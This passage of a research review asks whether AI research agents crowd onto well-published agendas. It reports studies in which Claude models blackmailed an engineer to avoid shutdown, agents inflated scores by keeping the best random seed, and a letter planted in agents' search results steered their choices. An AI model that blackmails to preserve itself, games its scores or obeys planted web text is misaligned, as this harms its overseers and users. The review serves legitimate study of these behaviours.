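The mechanism might still extend to projects. Nearly all documents about an agenda describe the problem and the methods, whereas the added documents showed an AI making a decision and giving its reasons. The equivalent for agenda C would be accounts of an AI research agent that considers several projects and picks C. If showing the decision and the reasons is what matters, a hundred such accounts might make a model more likely to propose C than a thousand technical papers would. The accounts would also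 have to compete with the rest of the training text. The added documents for any one question made up only about 0.0004% of that text, but those for the other 2,670 questions taught much the same lesson. Accounts written to promote a single agenda would probably not have such reinforcement.

### How far later training carries over

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is the best evidence that post-training can change a model's behavior broadly. In 2025 the company found that models acting as agents in fictional scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause and tried several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why*.

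They concluded that the behaviour came mostly from pretraining and that post-training had failed to cover it. Almost all of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was chat without tools. When the model had tools and was in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a story. One scenario supported this explanation: Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

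This account matters for research agents because post-training may also include little training on choosing research projects. If so, pretraining would influence that choice more than it influences everyday chat. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this, and developers who train agents to do research may already have added more.

Training the model on similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well worked poorly at first, but much better once the example answers also explained the AI's values. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of bad conduct across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

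| Added training | Tokens | Bad conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. In those training examples, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, in ordinary chat without tools. Yet the model behaved as well on the tests as one trained on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests. It also did better on a separate, broader audit, where training on scenarios similar to the tests had brought little improvement. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's statement of its values, the rate rose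 to 19%.

By analogy, training an agent on a few thousand well-reasoned discussions of what makes a safety project worth doing might change its proposals more than training it on far more sample plans. The discussions might also change its proposals without naming any agenda. That result would favour the post-training view, because a small amount of late text would have outweighed a large amount of early text.

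Kutasov and colleagues also tested a remedy that is harder to classify as pretraining or post-training. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on documents about Claude's values and stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents about Claude's values lasted through reinforcement learning. These documents resembled pretraining text, and they taught the model facts about Claude's values better than chat transcripts with the same content. So writing about how an AI behaves can have a lasting effect on a commercial model, at least when the developer supplies millions of tokens of it after the main pretraining.

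However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment came from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later. The two are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct training generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer who rewarded an agent for varied proposals in biology could easily find that it still proposed the same few projects in AI safety.

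How post-training generalizes can depend on what a model was trained on earlier. After pretraining and before fine-tuning, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on invented documents discussing a specification, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Asking whether post-training overrides earlier text is therefore partly misleading, because the same examples can teach different lessons to models trained on different text. Suppose a developer fine-tunes two agents on the same sample plans, all of them small, careful experiments. An agent already trained on arguments for measuring dangers before building defences might learn to favour measurement, while one trained on text about the need to save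 computing time might just learn to favour projects that use little of it.

Post-training data can also pass on habits from another model, because developers often have an existing model, called the teacher, write the example answers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in the same kind of fictional scenario. They traced both traits largely to its teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different teacher's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. An agent could similarly inherit a tendency to propose agenda A from a teacher whose pretraining data contained far more about A than the agent's did. Counting documents in the agent's own pretraining data would then give the wrong explanation for its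 choice, and removing every sample plan that mentioned A might not change that choice.

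## Do research agents crowd where the literature is crowded?

If post-training makes a model return to its most typical answer, many agents running on that model should keep proposing similar projects. Researchers have looked for this in fields from medicine to sociology, though without counting pretraining documents. Their work covers two kinds of crowding, and either can occur without the other. Agents' ideas can resemble one another, and they can fall in areas where people have already published a lot. If a hundred agents all proposed agenda C, their ideas would be very similar but far from the areas with the most publications.

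### How widely agents' ideas spread

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 ideas from agents with human papers. Tang and Yang grouped papers that cite the same earlier work into research areas and used 155 of these areas across 12 fields. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area and had to propose one new idea.

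They combined five models with five frameworks, which are programs that organize a model's work into steps. The simplest framework prompted the model once for an idea. Of the other four, one had the model criticize and revise its idea, one had it develop a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, one had it simulate a dialogue between a postdoc and a PhD student, and one had it run a tournament between rival hypotheses. In these four, the model could also search for more papers. All five frameworks prompted for novelty, and one prompt required an idea "unlike anything seen before".

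To compare the ideas with human papers, Tang and Yang had a model extract the research question and method from each text. A second model turned each extract into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. They measured the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

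| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the average of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human figure for breadth comes from the starting papers, and the human figures for the other two measures come from later papers that cite at least one starting paper.

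The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and less spread out in every field except mathematics, where they were very slightly more so. Mixing models did not help much, since two ideas from different models were on average 0.570 apart, still less than two human papers. GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model of the five, produced the narrowest set, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers, though Tang and Yang could afford only 2,400 runs with it.

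Some of this gap may come from the set-up. Each idea drew on five papers, and mixtures resemble one another more than their ingredients do. Two human papers from the same area have an average similarity of 1 − 0.599, or 0.401. Suppose the five papers in a starting set are more alike, with an average similarity of 0.6. If an agent did nothing but average its five papers, the distance between two such averages from different sets would be about

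1 − 0.401/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.41.

The denominator scales the average back up, because averaging five lists that point in different directions gives a shorter list. The agents' ideas varied much more than such averages would, so the agents did more than average their starting papers. But even a mild pull towards the middle of those papers could account for the difference between 0.554 and 0.599. A fairer comparison would be with ideas that people write from the same five abstracts.

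The keyword result is hard to interpret. Tang and Yang took the most frequent tenth of the keywords in each field's papers from the following year, then checked how many appeared in the agents' ideas. If the agents had favored the most popular topics in a field, they should have scored well on this measure. They scored worse than people, even though the models' pretraining data probably included many of the later papers. The low scores could still reflect narrowness, since a set of ideas that repeats the same keywords covers fewer of them. A lack of ability does not seem to explain the scores, because the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, covered 36.3% of the keywords and a 31-billion-parameter model only 25.9%.

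### The pull of the starting papers

In all 12 fields, the agents stayed closer to their starting papers than later human authors did. The five starting papers were in the prompt, so this closeness shows the influence of context rather than of what the models learned in pretraining. An agent given five abstracts about agenda C would probably stay close to C, however rare C was in its pretraining data.

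Frameworks that could search for more papers produced ideas farther from the starting papers. The simplest framework, which could not search, produced ideas at a distance of 0.265, while the four that could search ranged from 0.313 to 0.382. The comparison with human papers somewhat exaggerates the gap between humans and agents. A later human paper counted if it cited any one of the five starting papers, perhaps only in passing, whereas the agents were given all five and told to build on them.

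The agents mostly kept the question and changed the method. Only 10.5% of their ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a method that was absent. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. Models assigned these labels, and three models all gave the same label for 74% of the questions, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. An agenda's central question largely defines it, so an agent that starts from a few papers on agenda A will probably suggest another way of doing A.

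Instructions can also make ideas converge. The framework with the postdoc and the PhD student moved furthest from the starting papers, with a distance of 0.382, yet its ideas were the least spread out of the five, with a breadth of 0.541. A likely reason is that its prompt asked the agents in every field to specify which machine learning models to use and what datasets to look for. Plans about forest governance and egg cell maturation will look more alike if both have to include a machine learning model.

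This supports the context view and fits the large shifts Fujimura saw after changing a sentence or two of an agent's instructions. It also means that the frameworks, rather than the models, may cause some of the narrowness people often complain about in agents. Ha (2026), for example, writes in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a "limited ideation radius".

Tang and Yang's experiment can't show whether agents prefer crowded areas, because the researchers assigned the areas. An agent that received five papers on heavy-ion physics couldn't choose a more popular area.

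### References from memory

Reference lists show more clearly what models bring up by themselves. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues took 166 machine learning papers, hid the references in their introductions and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements without searching. The median citation count of its suggestions was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias remained when the researchers accounted for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

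Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment across all of science in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and collected 274,951 suggested references. About 90% of the suggestions that matched a real work were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the human authors' references.

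Fewer than half of the suggestions matched a real work, which could distort these figures. A model is more likely to garble the details of an obscure paper than a famous one, so the suggestions that match real works will tend to be famous even if the model was drawing on a wider range. To test this, Algaba and colleagues compared the real works suggested for each paper with an equal number of its most cited human references. The suggested works still had more citations.

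Newer models give another reason to doubt that garbling explains the pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers ten of them. The median citation count of the real papers they suggested ranged from 359 to 1,132, and the two models that invented the most references had the lowest medians. If garbling were the main cause, those two should have had the highest medians, because only their most famous suggestions would have come out intact. The paper compares these medians with 50 to 100 citations for a typical work in the same fields, but this comparison exaggerates the bias, because people also cite famous papers more than typical ones.

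These results mostly concern salience, and the frequency view predicts them because every citation puts a paper's title into one more document. But researchers also cite papers because they are useful, so a model that recommended the most useful works would list many of the same ones. None of these studies counted how often the papers appeared in the models' training text, and even with those counts it would be hard to separate the effect of fame from that of quality.

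*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models did not have to recall papers from memory. Each prompt showed a model 30 papers picked at random from a fixed collection of 120 real ones, and the model chose which to cite. Every model cited a few papers far more often than random selection would produce, and never cited some others even though they appeared in many prompts. Domain experts completed 53 of the same prompts, in which each paper appeared about 13 times, and showed no comparable effect.

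So models can narrow their choices even when they are given every option. This is also evidence against the merit view, because if the favoured papers were the best ones to cite, the experts should have concentrated on them too. However, the comparison may not be direct. If different experts completed different prompts, their individual preferences would partly cancel out, whereas one model would apply the same preferences to all 53. The unequal citations also don't show what the favoured papers had in common, which might have been familiarity from pretraining or clearer abstracts.

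### Are crowded topics a sensible choice?

On the merit view, an agent may be right to choose a well-studied topic because it does better work there. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tested whether agents do better work on such topics, using data from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. In that project, agents write complete economics papers, and a language model compares papers in pairs in a tournament that also includes human papers from leading journals.

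Zampa measured how crowded each paper's topic was by comparing its abstract with about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000. For each paper, Zampa found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

S = (1/100) Σ e^((s − 1)/τ),

where s is the similarity of each of these abstracts to the paper's own, and τ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity declines. With τ at 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum, while one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A high score therefore means that many people have written something very similar.

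Among 928 papers by agents, those on more crowded topics did better. A rise of one standard deviation in S was associated with 45 more points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). A 45-point lead raises a paper's chance of beating an otherwise equal paper from 50% to about 56%. Human papers were rated 480 points higher than the agents' papers on average, so 45 points is less than a tenth of that gap.

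The model that judged the tournament may have caused some of this effect by favouring familiar topics, although it was instructed to reward questions that challenge conventional wisdom. Zampa argues that a biased judge would have favoured familiar topics in human papers too, and found no clear effect there. But the estimate for human papers, based on only 41 of them, was 11 points with an interval from −34 to 56, which includes the 45 points found for agents. The difference between agents and people was not statistically significant on the Elo scale, though it was on a second rating. Using human judges would be a better test of whether the judge caused the effect.

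If the effect is real, an agent trying to produce the best paper it can has good reason to choose agenda A over agenda C. If A's literature were two standard deviations denser than C's, the agent's paper on A would win about 63% of comparisons with an otherwise equal paper on C.

Frequency could still matter. Zampa attributes agents' better performance on crowded topics to training data that probably contained more about those topics. If so, A is the sensible choice for this agent partly because of the document counts, and a few thousand more documents about C could make C sensible too. The merit and frequency views would then predict the same proposals, but they would differ on the reason for them and on whether A is the more important problem. Zampa measured how well agents did on crowded topics, not whether they tended to choose them.

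Citations can also help test whether agents choose well. Tang and Yang scored each idea by the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, compared with typical papers from the same area and year. On average, the agents' ideas scored about 1.5 times the typical level, and later human papers scored about 1.6 times. The gap was widest in computer science. This is mild evidence against the merit view, since an agent with good judgement should have proposed ideas closer to more influential papers.

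The score is crude, though. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its correlation with the papers' own citations was only 0.155. The size of the gap is also unclear, because the overall average for agents (0.387 on a logarithmic scale) is lower than the average for any of the five frameworks (0.411 to 0.427). GPT-5.4 scored 0.472, against 0.464 for people. This fits the merit view if judgement improves with capability, but the sample was small and from a single year. Citations also partly measure popularity, so a high score could also mean that a model has chosen a popular topic.

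### What variety is worth

Even a single agent can make a mistake by choosing the most familiar approach every time, because a researcher usually gets more than one attempt. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this at Meta with MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions in which agents can win medals. They analysed 11,000 attempts by agents built on six language models. Each agent first drafted up to five ideas, and the researchers recorded which type of machine learning model each idea would use.

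The framework made a large difference, even with the same underlying model, OpenAI's o3. Two types made up 70% of one framework's first drafts, while four types made up 68% of another's. Agents with more varied ideas also won more medals. Agents built on the three stronger models used an average of 3.5 types per task, against 2.8 for the rest. But stronger models may have learned more techniques, so this correlation doesn't show that variety helped.

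The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions. They removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told some agents to come up with similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent tried no more than two types rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one framework and 8.4 with another.

This is good evidence that the instructions mattered, but variety may not explain the whole loss. The researchers also removed the original request for a simple first idea, then moderately complex ones, then advanced ones, so some agents may have done worse because nobody asked them for an advanced solution.

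Variety could help even if each unfamiliar approach is less likely to work than the familiar one. Suppose a familiar approach works on half of all tasks, and repeating it on the same task gives the same result, so five attempts still succeed on half of the tasks. If an agent instead tries five unfamiliar approaches, each of which works on 30% of tasks independently of the others, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of tasks. The same reasoning applies to a hundred agents that each choose one project.

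But variety helps only if someone can recognize which attempt worked. MLE-bench scores each attempt within hours. A researcher may need years to find out whether a safety agenda was good, so an agent that tries five has no score to use in choosing which to continue.

### Agents that see one another's results

In November 2026, a team led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall published *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint about 936 agents that worked alongside one another for twelve weeks. Thirty-five human laboratories supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies, shared them on a preprint server and reviewed each other's work. Maier (2026) also describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

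In the project's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores gathered around whichever approach took an early lead instead of exploring. The approach need not have been common in their pretraining data, as long as it was ahead when the other agents looked. A group of safety agents could therefore converge on agenda C if one of them reported an early success with it, even though C is rare in the literature.

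The agents' studies were careful but rarely introduced anything new. Frances Jones makes the same point in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). The clearest comparison is in continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. On this subject, 90% of 166 human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not propose a solution.

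That comparison favours people, because all the human papers had been accepted at major conferences, where reviewers look for new methods. The agents' studies had not been selected this way, and the project gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. A blinded comparison with 202 ordinary preprints found a much smaller gap in novelty, of 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. But two language models gave those ratings after reading only the text, and in the project's own tests, all 21 set-ups of that general kind failed a simple check with scrambled words.

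The 20% doesn't necessarily contradict Tang and Yang's finding that 90.4% of ideas contained a new method, because the two figures are based on very different standards. Tang and Yang called a method new if it was missing from five particular papers, whereas the standard in the continual learning comparison was a contribution to the field. Many ideas could meet Tang and Yang's standard by borrowing a well-known method from elsewhere. Proposing an idea is also easier than carrying it out and showing that it works.

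The experiment provides little evidence about which topics agents would choose for themselves, because people set the topics. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI agents were the main authors and reviewers, but its papers have the same problem because human co-authors may have chosen the topics. Researchers could still use the 936-agent project to trace how topics spread between agents within each laboratory's remit, since its papers, code, reviews and chat logs are all public (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*).

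### People crowd too

Human researchers don't spread out evenly either. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They took ten distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the keywords were used each year. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when one dominates.

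The coefficient stayed flat at about 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 over eight years, while AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Some of the recent rise may come from authors using language models to write their abstracts, which could make the wording more uniform, but the rise began years before such tools were common.

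Lu and colleagues also tracked researchers who changed subfield. Of 918,862 moves, 53.8% ended in AI. If as many people left AI as joined it, moves into AI could make up at most half of the total, so the figure implies a moderate net shift, with at least about 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it.

A successful method attracts jobs, funding and students, and it may also be the best one available, so people crowd around it for reasons that have little to do with how often they have read about it. Agents could likewise crowd into a popular area because it has public data and ready-made code. Unless researchers can rule out these practical advantages, such crowding is weak evidence that the frequency of an idea in pretraining data shapes what agents propose.

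The models behind research agents also learn from a literature that people have already narrowed. A model pretrained on recent computer science papers would propose a narrower range of ideas than one pretrained on papers from before 2017, even if both exactly reproduced the proportions of ideas in their training text.

Reviewing could narrow the range further. Several large conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more of them. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues, this rule let the most prolific authors dominate the pool of reviewers, and the accepted papers clustered around those authors' tastes. The simulation is simple, with settings chosen by hand, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a forecast. But the mechanism would be stronger in a field where agents wrote and reviewed most of the papers, because agents running on one model may all share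 the same tastes, while prolific people's tastes differ.

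## What agents choose when told to do safety research

In most of the experiments on crowding, people set the topic and the agents decided only what to do with it. Averroes Labs, which studies how research agents pick projects, left the topic open. For its study *Many agents, few projects*, it had 120 agents based on leading models each choose an AI safety project. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that two agents picked the same project about as often as if each had chosen at random from 60 equally likely projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number for the same agents was about 890.

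### Measuring how crowded the choices were

Both figures are effective numbers of projects. To calculate one, find the chance that two agents picked at random have chosen the same project, then divide one by that chance. If a share pᵢ of the agents choose project i, two agents both choose it with probability pᵢ², so the effective number is

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

If 60 projects are equally popular, two agents choose the same one 1 time in 60, and N is 60. Fantl gives no formula, but dividing one by the chance of a match fits the comparison with an even split. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity.

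A group of 120 agents contains 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs. An effective number of 60 means that about 119 pairs match, and 890 means that about 8 do. The effective number can exceed the number of agents because it measures how rare matches are, not how many different projects the agents chose. The higher figure is less precise. If it is based on eight matching pairs, the true value could plausibly be between about 450 and 2,100, all of which is still far above 60.

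The difference would matter a lot to anyone paying for the research. If 120 agents choose at random from 60 equally popular projects, they cover about 52, and each agent has an 86% chance of sharing its project with another agent. If they choose from 890 equally popular projects, they cover about 112, and the chance of sharing falls to about 13%.

Very different patterns of choices can produce the same effective number. If 16 agents choose one project and the other 104 all choose different ones, 120 pairs match, which is almost exactly the number expected if all 120 agents chose at random among 60 equally popular projects. The effective number also depends on how broadly the researchers define a project. Two agents that propose different experiments to measure flattery in chatbots match if "measuring flattery" counts as one project, but not if each experiment counts separately.

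The Averroes figures are good evidence that agents get in one another's way, but they don't show whether agents gather where people have published most. The main difficulty is that a project is much narrower than an agenda. The 90%, 9% and 1% split between agendas A, B and C has an effective number of only 1.2 agendas. Yet agents could spread over 60 projects whether nearly all of them worked on A or a third of them worked on each agenda.

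### What the random draw adds

Averroes recommends a method in which an agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each. The agent weights each option by how much promising work it contains, then uses a random number generator to pick one according to the weights. It divides the chosen option in the same way and continues until it has a single question it could test with a first experiment.

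Matches become rare when agents repeat the draw. If all the agents write the same lists with the same weights, and two agents have a 1 in 5.5 chance of drawing the same option in each round, the chance that they have the same project after four rounds is 1 in 5.5⁴, or about 1 in 915. The agents can spread out this much without any of them having an unusual idea.

According to Fantl, when agents listed options and then picked their favourite, their choices were not clearly more varied than those of agents with no help. As with verbalized sampling, a varied list makes little difference if the agent always picks the option it rates highest.

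A random draw doesn't remove the influence of frequency, because frequency can still affect the weights an agent assigns to its options. An agent that gives agenda A a weight of 90% because A is familiar will draw A 90% of the time. Averroes also tells agents not to lower an option's weight because it seems crowded, on the grounds that the draw prevents crowding. The draw does this among agents that use it, but it doesn't account for the people and other agents already working on A, unless an agent gives A a lower weight because it judges that they have left little promising work to do.

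### One page in the search results

In a second experiment, Averroes tested whether a web page could persuade agents to use the draw. It ran about 5,300 agents on six Claude and GPT models, with varied instructions and frameworks, and told them to find a research direction. The researchers inserted a link to a letter describing the draw into the agents' search results, then recorded whether they opened the letter and followed it. They tried about 50 versions of the letter. The table shows how many agents ran the draw in some of the comparisons Fantl reports.

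| Change | Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New title | GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 20 | 15 of 16 |
| Asking readers to pass the letter on | Claude Opus | 56 of 105 | 29 of 105 |
| Telling agents to look for advice for AI agents, not research advice in general | OpenAI models | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Adding a link to the letter to a page about the original study | Not specified | 1 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

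The title mattered more than anything in the body of the letter. The old title was an instruction to draw a project at random if nobody had assigned a topic. The new title described the letter as an explanation of how to pick a good project when many agents are picking at once, which is closer to what the agents had searched for. If the title made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about once in 100,000 comparisons, so testing 50 versions can't explain the gap.

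Agents tended to skip the letter when its title or opening line was an order to run the procedure, and OpenAI's agents often replied that a web page had no authority over their task. Agents also needed to recognize that the advice was meant for them. Those looking for general guidance on choosing a research direction often chose classic advice for human scientists instead.

The letter also had no effect on some agents. In 221 attempts at a literature review, OpenAI agents never opened it, whatever its title, so the true rate of opening it is very unlikely to be above about 1.4%. Claude Opus usually opened the letter during a literature review, but ran the draw in only 18 of 70 cases. Many research agents start with a literature review, so a page of advice could easily have no effect on them.

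The study recommended the same procedure as the letter, but only one of the 28 agents that found just the study used the procedure. Most papers about a safety agenda resemble the study more than the letter, because they report results and don't address someone deciding what to work on. So a research group that wants agents to consider agenda C might achieve more by writing one page on how to choose a safety project than by writing several more papers about C.

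This is the best evidence so far for the context view, because changing a title or adding a link took the procedure from rare to almost universal without any change to the models' training. But the highest rates probably overstate what the letter would do elsewhere, because Averroes kept revising it in response to these tests. Averroes also inserted the link into the search results, whereas a real page would have to rank well enough for agents to see it.

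The letter also doesn't promote any particular agenda. It changed how agents chose, and Fantl reports no test of a page that did promote one. Agents that accept advice on how to choose might be more suspicious of a page that tells them which problem to work on, especially given how they responded to orders.

Fantl also hopes to influence agents through their training, and points out that future models may train on the post. The experiment doesn't test this, because all the agents that used the letter found it while working. A single page would also be a tiny part of any pretraining corpus.

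### Giving each agent its own direction

Anthropic's automated researchers had less freedom than the Averroes agents because people chose the problem for them and they chose only the method. But they worked for days and could see how well each idea performed, so their work shows what happens after an agent's first choice.

In work that Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels to learn from. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is

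(result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result),

so 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. A team of nine agents reached 0.97 in five days.

The researchers compared two such teams. In one, each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction, and in the other the agents received no directions. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of method, and the researchers measured variety with the Shannon entropy,

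H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the share of the agents working on family i. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to an even split over 2^H families. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

The agents could read one another's findings, so those without directions may have copied whatever worked first, as the agents in the 936-agent project did. They also seem to have shared a default. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, and those ideas leaned heavily towards self-training too, although there were no results to copy. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Self-training might be Claude's default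 because it is common in the literature, or because it is an obvious approach when correct labels are missing.

The agents seem to have lost little by working on less obvious ideas. Several directions that the researchers had expected to fail worked well. For example, one agent kept only the training examples whose weak labels fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data, and scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results count, trying a variety of ideas may matter more than having good research taste.

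Their evidence for this is limited. They ran one team in each condition, so luck could account for part of the difference. Some scores are probably also too high, because agents could submit unlimited attempts and sometimes kept whichever random seed scored best. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Starting from human ideas

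If an idea in the instructions can steer an agent, a team given human ideas should propose different methods from a team that chooses its own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each proposed method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a model, which was then scored on benchmarks.

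The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of these ideas. They had to implement it faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

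The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had proposed one. This comparison favours the agents, since their best method came from roughly 150 attempts and the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

A smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, tracked the effect of human ideas over the course of each run. Seven teams received no idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received five different ideas. The researchers sorted the teams' methods into eight families. Teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally used families, while teams with a shared idea began with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were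 at about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

Writing an idea into the instructions affected what the agents proposed at first but hardly affected where they ended up. This limits the context view, at least for problems with a score. The agents received a score after every attempt, which gave them a reason to drop a weak starting idea. An agent choosing between whole safety agendas gets no such score, so its starting idea could influence it for much longer.

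Chen and colleagues' finding that guidance didn't help seems to conflict with that of Wen and colleagues, who found that assigning directions kept a team's work varied and improved its score. The kind of guidance may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions and found that committing to specific ideas in advance worked badly, while Chen and colleagues assigned specific ideas. Chen and colleagues' later study also had more runs, so its result is less likely to be due to luck.

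The studies also disagree about whether variety improves results. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored, while Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that agents won fewer medals without instructions that encouraged varied ideas. Variety may matter mainly until an agent finds a method that works. In Chen and colleagues' runs, scores reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of the time.

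### Did the literature cause the convergence?

Chen and colleagues come closest to observing agents follow the literature. Across 1,601 proposed methods, agents working on the same problem mostly used the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by J. Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues describe this convergence as "driven by the dominant literature".

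That explanation is plausible, but it leaves open how the literature influenced the agents. Before proposing anything, every agent read a survey of existing methods that four other agents had written after searching the web. The survey included the best-known papers on the problem, so an approach could dominate because it was common in the pretraining data or because it was prominent in the survey. The reliance on a single paper for sycophancy suggests that prominence may matter more than the number of documents.

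The rules also barred agents from using answers from a more capable model, and the researchers attribute the rarity of reinforcement learning to the limit of 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents strongly favored their default approach, but on two of the problems they switched to a different one about halfway through, once it scored better.

The researchers repeated the sycophancy work without internet access or a literature survey and compared the scores. They could also check which methods the agents chose in those runs. If the agents still trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers nearly every time, the survey can't have caused that choice, and pretraining or the rules of the task would become more likely explanations.

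In two further runs, the agents could train a model only if a judge, also a language model, gave their method a novelty score above 60 out of 100, based on how surprising it was. The winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41, so they were no more novel than the agents' ordinary proposals. Benchmark results were as good as before or better. In a broader test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. This suggests that a simple rule can move agents away from their default methods without clearly worsening results, although two runs can't establish that.

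None of this shows how agents choose an agenda, because the researchers picked the ten problems. They chose them partly because they were widely studied and required each one to have public benchmarks, so an agent that would have preferred an obscure problem had no way to show it.

### Can models recognize a good safety project?

The merit view can explain the crowding only if models can tell good safety projects from weaker ones. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this with 92 pairs of research proposals. They estimate that experienced safety researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

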